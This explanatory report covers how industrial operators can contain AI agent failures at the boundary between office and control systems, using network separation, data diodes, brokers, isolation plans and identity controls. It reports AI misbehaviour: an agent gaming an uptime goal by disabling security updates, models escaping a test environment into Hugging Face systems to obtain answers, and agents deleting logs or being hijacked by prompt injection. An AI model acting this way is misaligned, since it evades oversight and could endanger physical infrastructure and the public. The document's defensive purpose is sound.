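# Containing AI agent failures at the boundary between information and operational technology

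## Office systems, industrial control and AI agents

A company that runs a power grid, a waterworks or a factory depends on two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles its data and business processes, such as email, accounting, purchasing and planning. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls its physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and valves. The two were once largely separate, but many companies now link them. The IT/OT boundary consists of the links, accounts and procedures through which each can affect the other.

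Companies are now also using AI agents on the office side of that boundary. An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Whether a failure in an agent that sorts email and drafts purchase orders could affect a pump depends on the everyday traffic between office and control systems, and on who or what checks that traffic on the way.

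### From a sensor to a business report, and back

A water utility may store treated water in a tower, where a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that directly runs a machine or process. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and starts or stops a pump to correct any difference. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator (the part that moves something) a control loop. Control loops run continuously, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. NIST's guide to OT security, which explains all this, was published in September 2023, and NIST began revising it with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

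Engineers commonly sort these parts into the levels of the Purdue model. The sensor and the pump are field devices at level 0, and the PLC is at level 1. The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, at level 2, is the software operators use to monitor and command many controllers at once. A SCADA server requests new readings from the tower and every other site at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples, and shows them on the operators' screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of process measurements that keeps the tower's readings for years. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, where an analyst uses figures from the historian to write a monthly report on water pumped and electricity bought.

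Now suppose the report shows that the utility does most of its pumping when electricity is expensive. A manager at level 4 emails a request for more pumping at night. An operator at level 2 enters a higher night-time set point, the SCADA server sends it to the PLC, and the PLC starts the pump sooner. The request had no physical effect until the operator entered the set point, and the operator could have refused.

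Some designs do not keep a person at that point. NIST also describes the industrial internet of things, in which sensors and machines use internet connections. In one standard architecture for it, business applications issue control commands, and a platform that may run in the cloud forwards them towards the equipment. Even in NIST's more traditional example of a large SCADA system, the corporate network has access to all the control centres, and staff can reach field sites remotely for troubleshooting. NIST drew these examples to show how the parts connect and left security measures for later chapters, so they are not models to copy, but they do show that a path from office to equipment is a normal feature of such systems.

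### Why OT differs from IT

The worst outcome in an office system is usually the loss or theft of data, or a service that stops. In OT it is death, injury or damage to the environment. Engineers use the term functional safety for safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. They reserve "safety" for this physical sense and use "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Either can fail without the other, as when an intruder steals data but causes no physical harm, or a badly tuned controller injures someone without any security breach. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities commonly have a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) whose only task is to bring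 the process to a safe state when a limit is passed.

Harm can occur without anyone taking over a controller. The incidents NIST lists include changed commands and alarm thresholds, but also false information that leads operators to take the wrong action. For example, a false low reading could lead a careful operator to overfill the tower. Losing communications can also cause harm. In one NIST scenario, a grid's control centre loses its microwave communications, a large generating unit goes offline as a result, and the imbalance spreads into a wide-area blackout.

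OT also has to keep running. Restarting a computer is routine in an office, but in a plant it may halt production, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead and test software updates at length before installing them. OT equipment also stays in use longer, typically 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five years for IT components, according to NIST. CISA and four other US federal bodies describe OT lifecycles of decades in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), their guide on how to stop trusting users and devices merely because they are inside a network.

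Much of this old equipment was built when isolation was its protection. Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at an industrial engineering firm, note in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that it has limited authentication and no encryption. Authentication checks that a message comes from its apparent sender. A device without it may act on any well-formed command, whoever sent it. Owners often cannot add authentication later because the device lacks the memory or computing power. CISA warns that logs also tend to be sparse, and on many older systems even a security scan could interrupt the process. A good deal of OT security therefore consists of keeping unwanted traffic away from devices that cannot reject it.

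Some common office security measures would make matters worse. Locking a screen after a few wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but dangerous in a control room during an emergency. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

### Why companies connect the two anyway

Engineers call the increasing integration of IT and OT "convergence". It is happening partly because manufacturers have moved to ordinary computers, operating systems and network equipment, which cost less than proprietary ones. The other cause is demand for data and access. Managers want to monitor production, maintenance staff and suppliers want to diagnose remote sites without driving to them, and planners want to match output to orders and prices.

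Krans and Idzikowski add a reason that bears directly on AI. Many industrial faults become apparent only when someone compares data from separate systems. In one example, a change to a welder on a production line creates electrical noise, and another machine begins to fail intermittently. An operator looking only at the failing machine could take a long time to find the cause, even though it is already in the data. In another example, temperature swings in a building, which the company treats as a matter of comfort, distort measurements and harm product quality. Software that can read both sets of data may catch such faults early, but it needs open access across the plant to do so.

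The same openness carries risk. CISA identifies accounts that work on both networks as one way an intruder can move from the office network into OT. Companies can restrict the connection, for instance with an intermediate network where traffic must stop for checks (a demilitarised zone, or DMZ) or with hardware that passes data in only one direction (a data diode), but few would now remove it altogether.

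### Where AI sits today

Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers prompts written in ordinary language. On its own, the model produces text, which a person can use or ignore. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a paper by six agencies from five countries, describes an agent as a model combined with tools for taking action, outside sources of data, a memory and a way of planning several steps ahead. The agent's owner gives it a goal, which may be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", along with permissions and conditions for starting work. Some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task.

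Most AI in industry is of another kind. Predictive models learn from past measurements to forecast a value or to flag a reading that looks wrong, and they have been in use for years. In their December 2025 guidance CISA and ASD's ACSC sorted the uses of AI by Purdue level:

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
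| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small predictive models on some modern controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems, operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
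| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT, analysis of OT data | AI agents and language models for business processes; threat detection across IT and OT data |

The agencies say that predictive models are generally used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. One plausible reason for the split is timing, since a control loop may need an answer within milliseconds. Another is reliability, since language models can make up claims that sound true. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

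In this picture, agents run on office systems, separate from the equipment. But the table is a set of examples, some "established" and some only "potential", and the agencies did not count installations. The separation is also incomplete in the agencies' own description. They include autonomous defence of both IT and OT systems at levels 4 and 5, and a defence system that can act on OT has some access to it. They also note that suppliers now build AI into some OT devices, which may need an internet connection to work.

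Later accounts differ on how far AI has moved into industrial control. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, wrote in September that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some early adopters are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee heads Dragos, a firm that sells OT security, and gives no numbers. Krans and Idzikowski, writing in July, say most industrial deployments of agents are at the earliest stage. The typical agent they describe notices that a machine's failures follow its operating cycles rather than the calendar and recommends a new maintenance schedule, and an operator then decides. They treat agents that rewrite control logic without a human as a long-term prospect. The two accounts are compatible if Lee is describing the most advanced companies and Krans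 and Idzikowski the majority, which seems the most likely reading.

Surveys are weaker evidence of agent use in industry than their headlines suggest. *Industrial AI adoption is surging despite growing security and infrastructure concerns* (de Looper, 2026) reports that Cisco, a maker of network equipment, found that most industrial organisations have moved AI into live operations, but "AI" there need not mean agents. According to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for OT security, while only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Security vendors sponsored that survey, which covered only AI for OT security. Krans and Idzikowski report that engineers and operators are also trying out AI tools on their own, often with no clear rules about how those tools may interact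 with critical systems, so official counts may miss much of this activity.

### Hijacked, errant and intruding agents

An agent can become dangerous to a plant in three distinct ways, and a control that works against one may be useless against another.

An attacker may hijack the organisation's own agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text placed in what the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can send this text to the agent directly or leave it in an email or web page that the agent will read. This works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is handling as one body of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker can then do whatever the agent is allowed to do. ASD's ACSC describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who has compromised one minor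 tool in its workflow uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted account made the changes. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy.

The organisation's own agent may also err or exceed its instructions with no attacker present. It may misread a vague request, or meet its goal literally in a way that defeats the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an agent told to maximise uptime switches off security updates because they cause restarts. A plant could plausibly give an agent such a goal, since OT operators value uptime above almost everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards deliberately off. The models broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of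 Hugging Face, an AI platform, to get the solution to the test.

In the remaining case, an intruder uses their own agent to do quickly what a skilled human intruder would otherwise do by hand. In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models got from the edge of a network to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, as Townsend reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026).

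The classification depends on whose network is at stake. The models in OpenAI's test were its own errant agents, but Hugging Face had an uninvited agent in its systems and had to defend against it whether or not any human meant harm. A company can filter what its own agent reads, which helps against hijacking but does little about a badly chosen goal. It can also cut the agent's permissions, which limits the damage from both hijacking and error. Neither measure affects an intruder's agent. Only barriers that apply to all traffic, whatever its origin, help against hijacked agents, errant agents and intruders' agents.

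### Employees, control programs and agents

Like agents, employees fall for fraudulent emails, misread instructions and take shortcuts, so much of the difference between them is one of degree. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and they may hand work to other agents in chains that no operator sees. ASD's ACSC observes that rules made for human staff do not always work for agents. In one of its examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, whereas a human technician might have questioned the request to delete the logs. It can also be hard to establish afterwards why an agent acted as it did.

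AI agents differ in kind from fixed automation. A PLC typically runs ladder logic, a program of explicit rules, and does the same thing each time under the same conditions, so engineers can test it thoroughly and then leave it alone for years. An agent may respond differently to two identical prompts, partly because developers usually build some randomness into language models and partly because the agent's surroundings have changed. It can also combine its tools in an order nobody foresaw. People buy agents for this flexibility, but it also means that no test before installation can cover everything an agent might do.

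ASD's ACSC says that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on the same hardware and networks as other software. To change the water level in the tower, an agent in the office needs either a path to something that can alter the set point and permission to use that path, or an operator who believes what the agent reports. Any other program or person in the office would need the same.

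## Network separation: what each design can and cannot block

A failure in an office system can affect physical equipment by four routes. Designs for separating the two networks differ mainly in which of these routes they block.

The command route exists where an agent is allowed to write to OT. Suppose the water utility lets a scheduling agent change the tower's night-time set point. If the agent errs, or an attacker hijacks it, a wrong value reaches the PLC as an ordinary command.

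The credential route exists where an agent's accounts also give it access to OT systems. An agent that resets passwords for office staff may have no tool that controls a pump. But if the office and the control room share a user directory, the agent can also reset the operators' passwords.

On the data route, an agent's output affects OT through schedules, recipes and operators' decisions. For example, an agent wrongly forecasts low demand for a holiday weekend, a planner puts the forecast into the pumping schedule, and operators who follow the schedule let the water tower run low. The agent itself sends nothing to OT. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that false information can mislead decision makers, causing unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts.

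An agent can disrupt a plant through the dependency route without sending it a message, by disabling something the plant relies on. For example, an agent told to cut computing costs might switch off a server that nobody had marked as important. If that server checks logins for the control room, the operators cannot log in and the utility stops pumping.

### Firewalls and the demilitarised zone

A firewall compares each message with a list of rules and either passes or drops it. The simplest rules check only the message's source, destination and type of service. Stateful firewalls also track ongoing exchanges, so they can let a reply through without a standing rule for it. A firewall with deep packet inspection reads the industrial command inside the message, so it can pass a request to read the water level but drop a request to change it. These distinctions come from *Secure connectivity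 principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries.

A single firewall still allows direct exchanges between office and plant wherever a rule permits them, and a DMZ is meant to end those exchanges. In the example architectures in NIST's guide to OT security, *SP 800-82r3*, all traffic between the business network and the plant must go through services in the DMZ. For the monthly pumping report, the plant's historian copies its measurements to a second historian in the DMZ, and the analyst's software (or an agent) queries the copy. Separate sets of firewall rules govern traffic on each side of the DMZ, and no message passes directly between plant and office. An intruder therefore has to get through several barriers, which CISA (2023) lists among the main benefits of the layout.

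The DMZ is itself a target because its services face the outside. NIST warns that an attacker who takes over one of them could move into the plant unnoticed. *The Purdue Model*, Mathezer's introduction for the training company SANS, recommends several single-purpose DMZs so that remote access and cloud traffic, for example, do not share one.

The firewall blocks the command route as long as no rule permits writes. Once the utility adds a rule that lets the scheduling agent change the set point, the firewall passes a hijacked agent's changes along with the correct ones. Deep packet inspection separates writes from reads, but it can't detect an unreasonable water level unless somebody has given it limits to check against. If the traffic is encrypted, the inspecting device has to decrypt it first, so an attacker who compromised that device could undermine everything that passes through it.

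### Zones, conduits and microsegmentation

A DMZ creates one boundary, but most plants need several because a safety system and an office-facing server need different protection. In IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, a zone is a group of systems with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between two zones. The owner first groups equipment by how critical and how exposed it is, then lists the data that has to pass between groups and permits only those flows. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes much the same approach. The utility might put the tower's PLC in one zone, its SCADA servers in another and its office agents in a third. The office zone's only conduit towards the plant would lead to the historian copy in the DMZ.

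CISA adds in its zero trust guide that each zone should be able to run on its own, relying as little as possible on outside networks. This is one of the few pieces of design advice relevant to the dependency route.

Systems inside a zone can often communicate freely. The UK NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to a flat network, one without internal divisions, to maintain one piece of equipment and can reach every other device. Microsegmentation makes the divisions smaller, sometimes down to a single device or type of message, so that a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. CISA describes permissions for individual data points within a PLC, which could let an account read the tower's level but not write the set point.

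Microsegmentation reduces how much equipment an agent or intruder can reach once inside OT. It does not block harmful commands to equipment the agent has permission to use. It is also laborious. Ginter, in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, a commentary on the January guidance, points out that firewalls on individual machines become harder to manage deeper in the plant because of suppliers' support agreements and strict change control. Ginter is from Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways and so has an interest in protection at the boundary.

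Experts disagree about how strongly networks must be separated. Many plants use virtual local area networks (VLANs), settings that keep groups of machines apart on shared network equipment. CISA's zero trust guide, from April 2026, lists VLANs among the techniques that give older plants a useful start, but warns that staff can misconfigure them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), isolation advice that CISA co-published three months later, is stricter. It describes such controls as "minimally effective" between vital and other systems and accepts them there only as an interim measure.

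The stricter view seems right for agents. When software settings separate two networks, changing those settings can reconnect them, so an office agent allowed to reconfigure the network might remove the barrier between itself and the plant. The Australian Signals Directorate wants staff to manage the equipment that separates networks only from the most trusted zone, which would rule out management by an agent in the office.

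Sources also disagree about access lists, the simple filtering rules in routers and switches. Mathezer notes that plants often use them between levels 2 and 3 because a firewall there could delay legitimate process traffic. The UK NCSC treats them as the minimum between zones, while Ginter thinks they have little security value.

### Whether the Purdue hierarchy still fits

Zones can take any shape, but the Purdue model stacks systems in levels. It is usually read to mean that traffic passes only between neighbouring levels. Engineers have argued for years about whether this still describes plants with cloud connections.

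In the best-known exchange, at the 2019 S4 industrial security conference, Mathezer recounts that Brad Hegrat declared the Purdue model essentially dead because "convergence killed it". The technical argument is that a level 1 device can now send its readings directly to a cloud service, without passing through the site's supervisory systems, the DMZ or the office network. In Automation World's *Is the Purdue Model Still Relevant?*, Vatsal Shah, chief executive of Litmus, argues that data doesn't inherently need to travel up through the layers. *Benefits of Adopting Secure Access Service Edge for Operational Technology Security*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, calls the six-level model obsolete where IT and OT each have their own connection to the cloud. Niedermaier's *Purdue Model Limitations* (2026), a set of teaching notes written with AI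 assistance, adds that virtualisation can place several Purdue levels on one physical machine, where traffic between them may never cross a physical firewall.

Hegrat's opponent, Joel Langill, agreed that the model was probably dead as a network architecture. But he argued that it was among the first to show how the parts of an industrial system should be layered, and that people who lose sight of this will forget why they wanted a hierarchy at all. Mathezer tends to agree. The model's creators never meant it as a security design, and it always divided systems by function. A plant still has sensors, controllers and supervisory software wherever the servers are. Mathezer would put devices that must reach the cloud in a dedicated zone, from which they can contact only their cloud controllers and the local systems they need. NIST's example for internet-connected sensors similarly gives them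 a separate network segment and routes their traffic through the firewall at the edge of the DMZ. In December 2025 CISA and its partner agencies still called the model "a widely accepted framework".

Nearly everyone in this dispute sells a related product or course. Litmus supplies edge computing, which processes data close to the machines. Owl Cyber Defense, which makes data diodes, describes the Purdue model as bypassed in *A New Model for Secure IIoT Connectivity*. Illumio's *The Purdue Model Evolved* calls for updating the model with microsegmentation, which Illumio sells, to cope with agentic AI. On the other side, SANS sells a course built around its own extension of the Purdue model.

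Hegrat and Langill disagreed less than the label "dead" suggests. Both accepted that the levels no longer reliably show where traffic goes, and Langill claimed only that they still help to show what each system is for. An AI agent's purpose is easy to confuse with its connections. A company can truthfully place an agent at level 5 because it does business work, while a cloud service links the same agent to a device at level 1. Only a map of actual connections would reveal that link, and both Niedermaier and the Australian Signals Directorate tell owners to draw one first.

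Some suppliers propose bringing the AI to the plant instead. In *Edge Computing Enables Industrial AI Without Compromising OT Integrity* (2026), Emerson, which makes control systems, presents edge computing as a way to use AI while protecting OT. The IEEE Computer Society has published the argument that local hosting keeps sensitive data within the plant's security boundary, at a higher cost. But an agent inside that boundary is on the same side of the firewall as the equipment, so the firewall does not protect the equipment from the agent's mistakes.

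### Connections that only OT can open

A plant that exchanges data with an office or a cloud service can still control which side starts the exchange. If the outside computer starts it, the plant must leave an opening in the boundary, called an inbound port, which outsiders can look for and try to use. UK NCSC therefore wants every connection to begin inside OT. The tower's historian opens a connection to the DMZ, sends its readings and closes the connection, so the firewall needs no inbound port. CISA and its partners recommend this pattern for AI in particular. The plant pushes out the data an AI system needs without giving the system lasting access.

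Commands from outside can still reach the plant when only the OT side can open connections. Most connections carry replies, and a stateful firewall lets in replies to requests from inside. If a program in the plant requests the best set point from a cloud service every evening and automatically applies whatever comes back, the service can change how the plant runs, even though every connection began in OT. Allowing only outbound connections keeps out uninvited traffic, but it blocks outside commands only if the plant never acts automatically on a reply.

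The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that, wherever possible, traffic flow only out of the operational technology network. In the simplest version, software sends data by a method that requires no reply, and network rules enforce the one-way flow. The NCSC also advises owners to switch connections off when nobody needs them.

### Brokers and jump hosts

Outsiders sometimes need access, for example when a supplier's engineer must repair a controller from another city. A broker allows this without exposing the controller. The engineer connects to the broker in the DMZ and proves their identity. The broker checks what they are allowed to do, then relays the session to that one device and records it. A jump host is a simpler option, a well-protected computer that the engineer logs in to first and then uses to log in to the plant. UK NCSC advises using one central path of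 this kind for all suppliers, instead of a separate entrance for each, because staff can then monitor and update it properly. All supplier access then depends on the security of that one system.

A broker can also stand between two programs, which matters more for agents. UK NCSC recommends checking messages at the boundary against a schema, a template of the structure and values that a valid message may have. Ginter compares two ways for an AI system in the cloud to send a factory the best settings it has worked out. In the first, the system writes them, encrypted, straight into several PLCs, and Ginter doubts that a firewall could judge whether the combined instructions are safe. In the second, it sends a short file to a production system inside the plant. The file may set a drum's orientation only to "low" or "high", and it gives the temperature as a percentage of the safe range instead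 of in degrees. This form makes the file easy to check against a template, and no value that passes can lie outside the safe range.

Ginter admits that most owners are stuck with whatever formats their suppliers provide. Even where the template exists, a request can pass the check and still be wrong. An agent could request the top of the permitted range every night in a valid file. A broker replaces an agent's open-ended power to command equipment with a short list of permitted requests, and the remaining danger depends on how well the people who wrote the list understood the process.

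If an agent tries to get in using credentials, a broker or jump host adds another login and a record of what happened, but it will still admit an agent that holds a valid login. Under the UK NCSC's "browse down" principle, staff should administer a system only from a device they trust at least as much as the system itself. Ginter reads this as ruling out remote engineering workstations as far as is feasible. The principle would also rule out an office computer on which an agent reads email from strangers.

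### Data diodes

A data diode uses hardware to make data flow in only one direction, whereas all the designs so far depend on software that someone can misconfigure or break into. Owl Cyber Defense's *A New Paradigm* describes the optical kind, in which a transmitter on one side sends light through a fibre to a receiver on the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so changing a setting or stealing a password cannot make data flow back. Owl sells these devices, but the UK NCSC gives the same reason for using them.

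Suppose the water utility installs a diode as the only link from its plant to its office. The historian sends its readings out, and an office agent analyses them. An attacker hijacks the agent through an email and has it try to raise the tower's set point. The attempt fails because there is no path from the office to the plant. An operator's stolen password would not help either, since the attacker could not reach a login screen in the plant.

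Suppose the hijacked agent keeps writing the weekly advice on pumping. It recommends a lower level at night and gives plausible reasons, such as cheap electricity and low demand. A manager approves the advice and phones the control room, where an operator enters the new set point. The tower runs low even though the diode has worked perfectly. But the diode also prevents the office from altering the readings on the plant's own screens, so an operator who compares the advice with those readings may notice that something is wrong.

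A diode cannot make up for the loss of an IT service. If the office systems fail, the utility may be unable to order treatment chemicals, and a plant without chemicals eventually has to stop. A plant whose only link is an outward diode is a partial exception. It cannot receive logins, time signals or anything else from the office, so its engineers have to provide these locally from the start. Ginter calls this arrangement "permanent" islanding. It exposes hidden technical dependencies at installation, before a crisis, but does not remove dependencies on deliveries, orders or people.

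The protection also covers only the diode's own link. In *Secure OT Data Flows Before Scaling AI*, the trade site IIoT World says the diode stops traffic from returning "through the same path". Traffic could still return through a supplier's modem or a forgotten radio link. The UK NCSC notes that an unsecured radio link inside an OT network may not appear on the network diagrams.

Diodes also have practical drawbacks. Many programs wait for an acknowledgement before they send more data, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can drop these exchanges and harm operations. *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2015), a paper published by SANS, recommends them for particular jobs, such as copying data or monitoring the state of systems, rather than as direct replacements for firewalls.

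Some companies now install diodes that send data into the plant. A simple inward diode forwards whatever arrives, including harmful data. The UK NCSC prefers a cross-domain solution, a set of controls that checks the content of the data as well as its direction, partly in hardware. It also advises against using two diodes in opposite directions to carry an ordinary two-way exchange, with software on the plant side processing what comes in. Ginter agrees, and notes that an attacker needs this kind of two-way loop to control a system remotely.

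### The eight principles of January 2026

UK NCSC and its partners organised their guidance as eight principles, which they describe as goals and not as minimum requirements:

1. Balance the risks and opportunities. The owner writes a business case for each connection, including any new dependencies it would create, and names a senior person who answers for the risk.
2. Limit the exposure of connectivity. Connections open from the OT side and only when someone needs them, and owners search for equipment that is visible from the internet.
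3. Centralise and standardise network connections. Outside access goes through a few well-kept paths.
4. Use standardised and secure protocols. Messages carry proof of their origin and integrity, and the boundary checks them against a known good form.
5. Harden the OT boundary.
6. Limit the impact of compromise.
7. Log and monitor all connectivity.
8. Establish an isolation plan.

Because owners often cannot update or replace old controllers, the fifth principle advises them to invest in boundary devices that they can update and replace without stopping the plant. The UK NCSC says owners should not use obsolete products as security controls at all. The principle also includes basic measures such as removing unused services, changing default passwords and giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Where the threat is high, the agencies suggest adding diodes or cross-domain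 solutions.

The sixth principle is based on the assumption that something will get through anyway. It distinguishes contamination, such as an infected laptop plugged into the production network, from lateral movement, in which an intruder works from one machine to the next. Segmentation is the main remedy for both. The most important part for AI agents is a short passage on separation of duties. Under it, monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT equipment and should "observe and analyse, not command". If a company followed this rule strictly, its office agents would have no command route, and the details of firewalls and brokers would matter only for exceptions and mistakes.

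Monitoring, the seventh principle, is in one respect easier in OT than in an office, because industrial traffic is repetitive and unusual activity stands out. But UK NCSC insists that anomaly detection must not replace blocking commands that the plant never uses. It warns that during maintenance, staff may switch off some alerts and an intruder could hide among the planned changes. It also wants the highest-priority alert whenever anyone uses a "break-glass" account, which bypasses normal controls in an emergency. A hijacked agent that sends plausible values from its usual account would trigger neither an anomaly alert nor a break-glass alert, so monitoring is likely to be weakest against failures that most resemble normal work.

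Under the eighth principle, an owner prepares to cut the plant off from outside influence, and UK NCSC describes three ways to do it. A site with a flat network or poor controls can only remove all its external connections. A site with good internal divisions can close a single service, such as one supplier's access, and leave the rest running. A site with diodes can cut everything else and keep its outgoing measurements flowing. Being able to close a single service would also let a company withdraw a misbehaving agent's access without disturbing production. In a common diode design that Ginter describes, an outward gateway runs in parallel with an ordinary firewall. In an emergency, staff switch off the firewall and the gateway keeps sending.

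### Planned isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate developed this last idea much further in its July advice. It distinguishes physical separation from isolation, which people often treat as the same thing. Physical separation means that OT shares no active equipment with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect OT and keep it running. Physical isolation requires physical separation, which takes time and money to build.

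The advice includes a plan for a fictional electricity transmission company, with five steps of increasing severity:

1. Staff working remotely lose their access to OT.
2. Staff on the company's own premises lose their remote access to OT as well.
3. The company cuts all links between OT and other systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other operators' control systems.
5. It isolates OT and its vital systems completely.

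The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) says operators should be able to isolate their vital OT for three months while maintaining critical services.

Most of the work of isolating a plant's network is finding which office systems the plant depends on. The Australian Signals Directorate lists common possible dependencies, including shared switches, storage and backups, the servers that run virtual machines, the directories that check logins and translate network names, and the source of the correct time. Many of these would be easy to overlook because people don't notice them until they fail. The agency recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing only some may miss dependencies. It also advises keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan.

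Planned isolation is the only design that directly addresses the dependency route, because an operator that has practised running for weeks without office systems can keep running if an agent deletes them. But isolated systems miss security updates, and outside experts see less of what is going on. Staff carry files in on removable media, which may be infected, and the machines that scan those media may be out of date. Some operators cannot fully isolate themselves because their sites are far apart and rely on a telephone company's network. The agency recommends that these operators use strong encryption on separate devices and treat the carrier's network as potentially hostile.

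Isolation also blocks commands only after someone orders it. A plan that waits for a management meeting would be too late to stop an intruder as fast as the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory test, and a bad set point from an agent with write permission takes effect even sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable. That is a reason to have the triggers for isolation ready, and perhaps to take the plan's first steps before there is any sign of an intruder, which the agency suggests doing when the general threat worsens.

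### The designs against the four routes

The entries below are based on how each design works when staff have set it up correctly, not on measurements from real sites. "Data diode" means an outward diode.

| Design | Command | Credential | Data | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall and DMZ | Blocks writes that no rule permits | Blocks direct logins from the office, but not a valid account that comes through a permitted service | Does not block | Does not block |
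| Zones and conduits | Confines writes to approved paths | Confines an account to the zones it can reach | Does not block | Helps if each zone can run alone |
| Microsegmentation | Limits which devices a command can reach | Limits how far a stolen account can spread | Does not block | Little effect |
| Connections opened only from OT | Blocks uninvited commands, but not instructions inside a reply | Blocks logins that begin outside | Does not block | Does not block; the plant may still need the reply |
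| Broker or jump host | A broker can limit requests to approved forms and ranges; a jump host only controls who gets in | Adds a login and a record, but admits anyone with valid credentials | A broker can reject impossible values in a file, but not plausible errors | Can add a dependency, since remote access stops if it fails |
| Data diode | Blocks on its own link | Blocks on its own link | Does not block advice that a person carries across | Does not replace a lost service; as the only link, it forces the plant to do without incoming ones |
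| Planned isolation | Blocks once in force | Blocks once in force | Stops automatic feeds, but not advice already adopted or carried in by staff | Main defence, if the operator has tested it |

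## Accounts, command limits and safety systems

Network separation cannot protect the water tower from a scheduling agent that the utility allows to change the set point. The remaining controls apply to the agent's account, the commands it sends and the equipment.

### Why office practice does not transfer directly

Many account controls come from zero trust, the practice of checking every request as if an intruder had already got in. In the April 2026 zero trust guide, CISA and its partners want OT owners to adopt these principles but call the blanket use of IT-focused tools in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible".

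Their main reason is that a security control can itself interrupt the process. For example, an encrypted connection that depends on a certificate may fail when the certificate expires. This is a nuisance in an office, but in a plant the lost message may be a command to a pump. CISA therefore considers digital signatures generally safer. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but leaves the message readable, so an expired certificate need not halt operations. Security software that blocks suspicious activity may similarly block an operator's normal work.

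CISA wants any change to zero trust rules to go through the plant's management-of-change process. Engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff each review the proposal, a manager authorises it, and staff back up the whole system before and after. Ramel reports in *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* that guidance hosted by the US Department of War goes further and describes standard IT security approaches as potentially dangerous in OT.

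CISA's guide covers people, suppliers and ordinary software but does not discuss AI agents. Applying it to agents is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because an agent needs an account and permissions much as an employee does.

### Separate identities

To keep IT credentials from giving access to OT, CISA advises owners not to connect the two identity systems directly. Any directory the plant uses, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, should be entirely separate from the office's. CISA cites intruders such as the group Volt Typhoon, who take credentials from office directories.

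With separate directories, the agent that resets office passwords could reset all of them without affecting an operator's login. People can still weaken this separation. If an engineer keeps a plant password in an office mailbox, an agent that can search the mailbox can find it.

Strict login controls must still let operators in during an emergency. CISA calls such access "non-negotiable" and suggests documented procedures, along with break-glass accounts where necessary that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. It also accepts that operators in some plants share a privileged account, as long as the owner adds physical controls and deals with employees who leave.

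An agent should not use such a shared account, since the logs could not show whether the agent or a person had acted. ASD's ACSC wants each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. In its guidance on AI in OT, CISA likewise asks for AI to be logged under a different identity from any ordinary user or machine. ASD's ACSC also wants a register of approved agents. Systems would refuse any agent not on it, and staff would regularly compare it with the agents actually running. The register matters because some agents can create others.

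A separate identity for each agent lets the utility withdraw one agent's access without disrupting anything else, and it helps investigators after an incident. It does not show that the agent is doing what its owner wants. ASD's ACSC also recommends attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent would probably pass that test, because prompt injection changes what the model reads without changing the code. An agent that has misread its instructions would pass too. Identity checks therefore work best against impostors and stolen keys, while containing hijacked or mistaken agents requires limits on what a genuine agent can do.

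### Permissions by task, time and data point

Least privilege, the principle of granting only the permissions a task requires, gives the utility several ways to restrict the scheduling agent.

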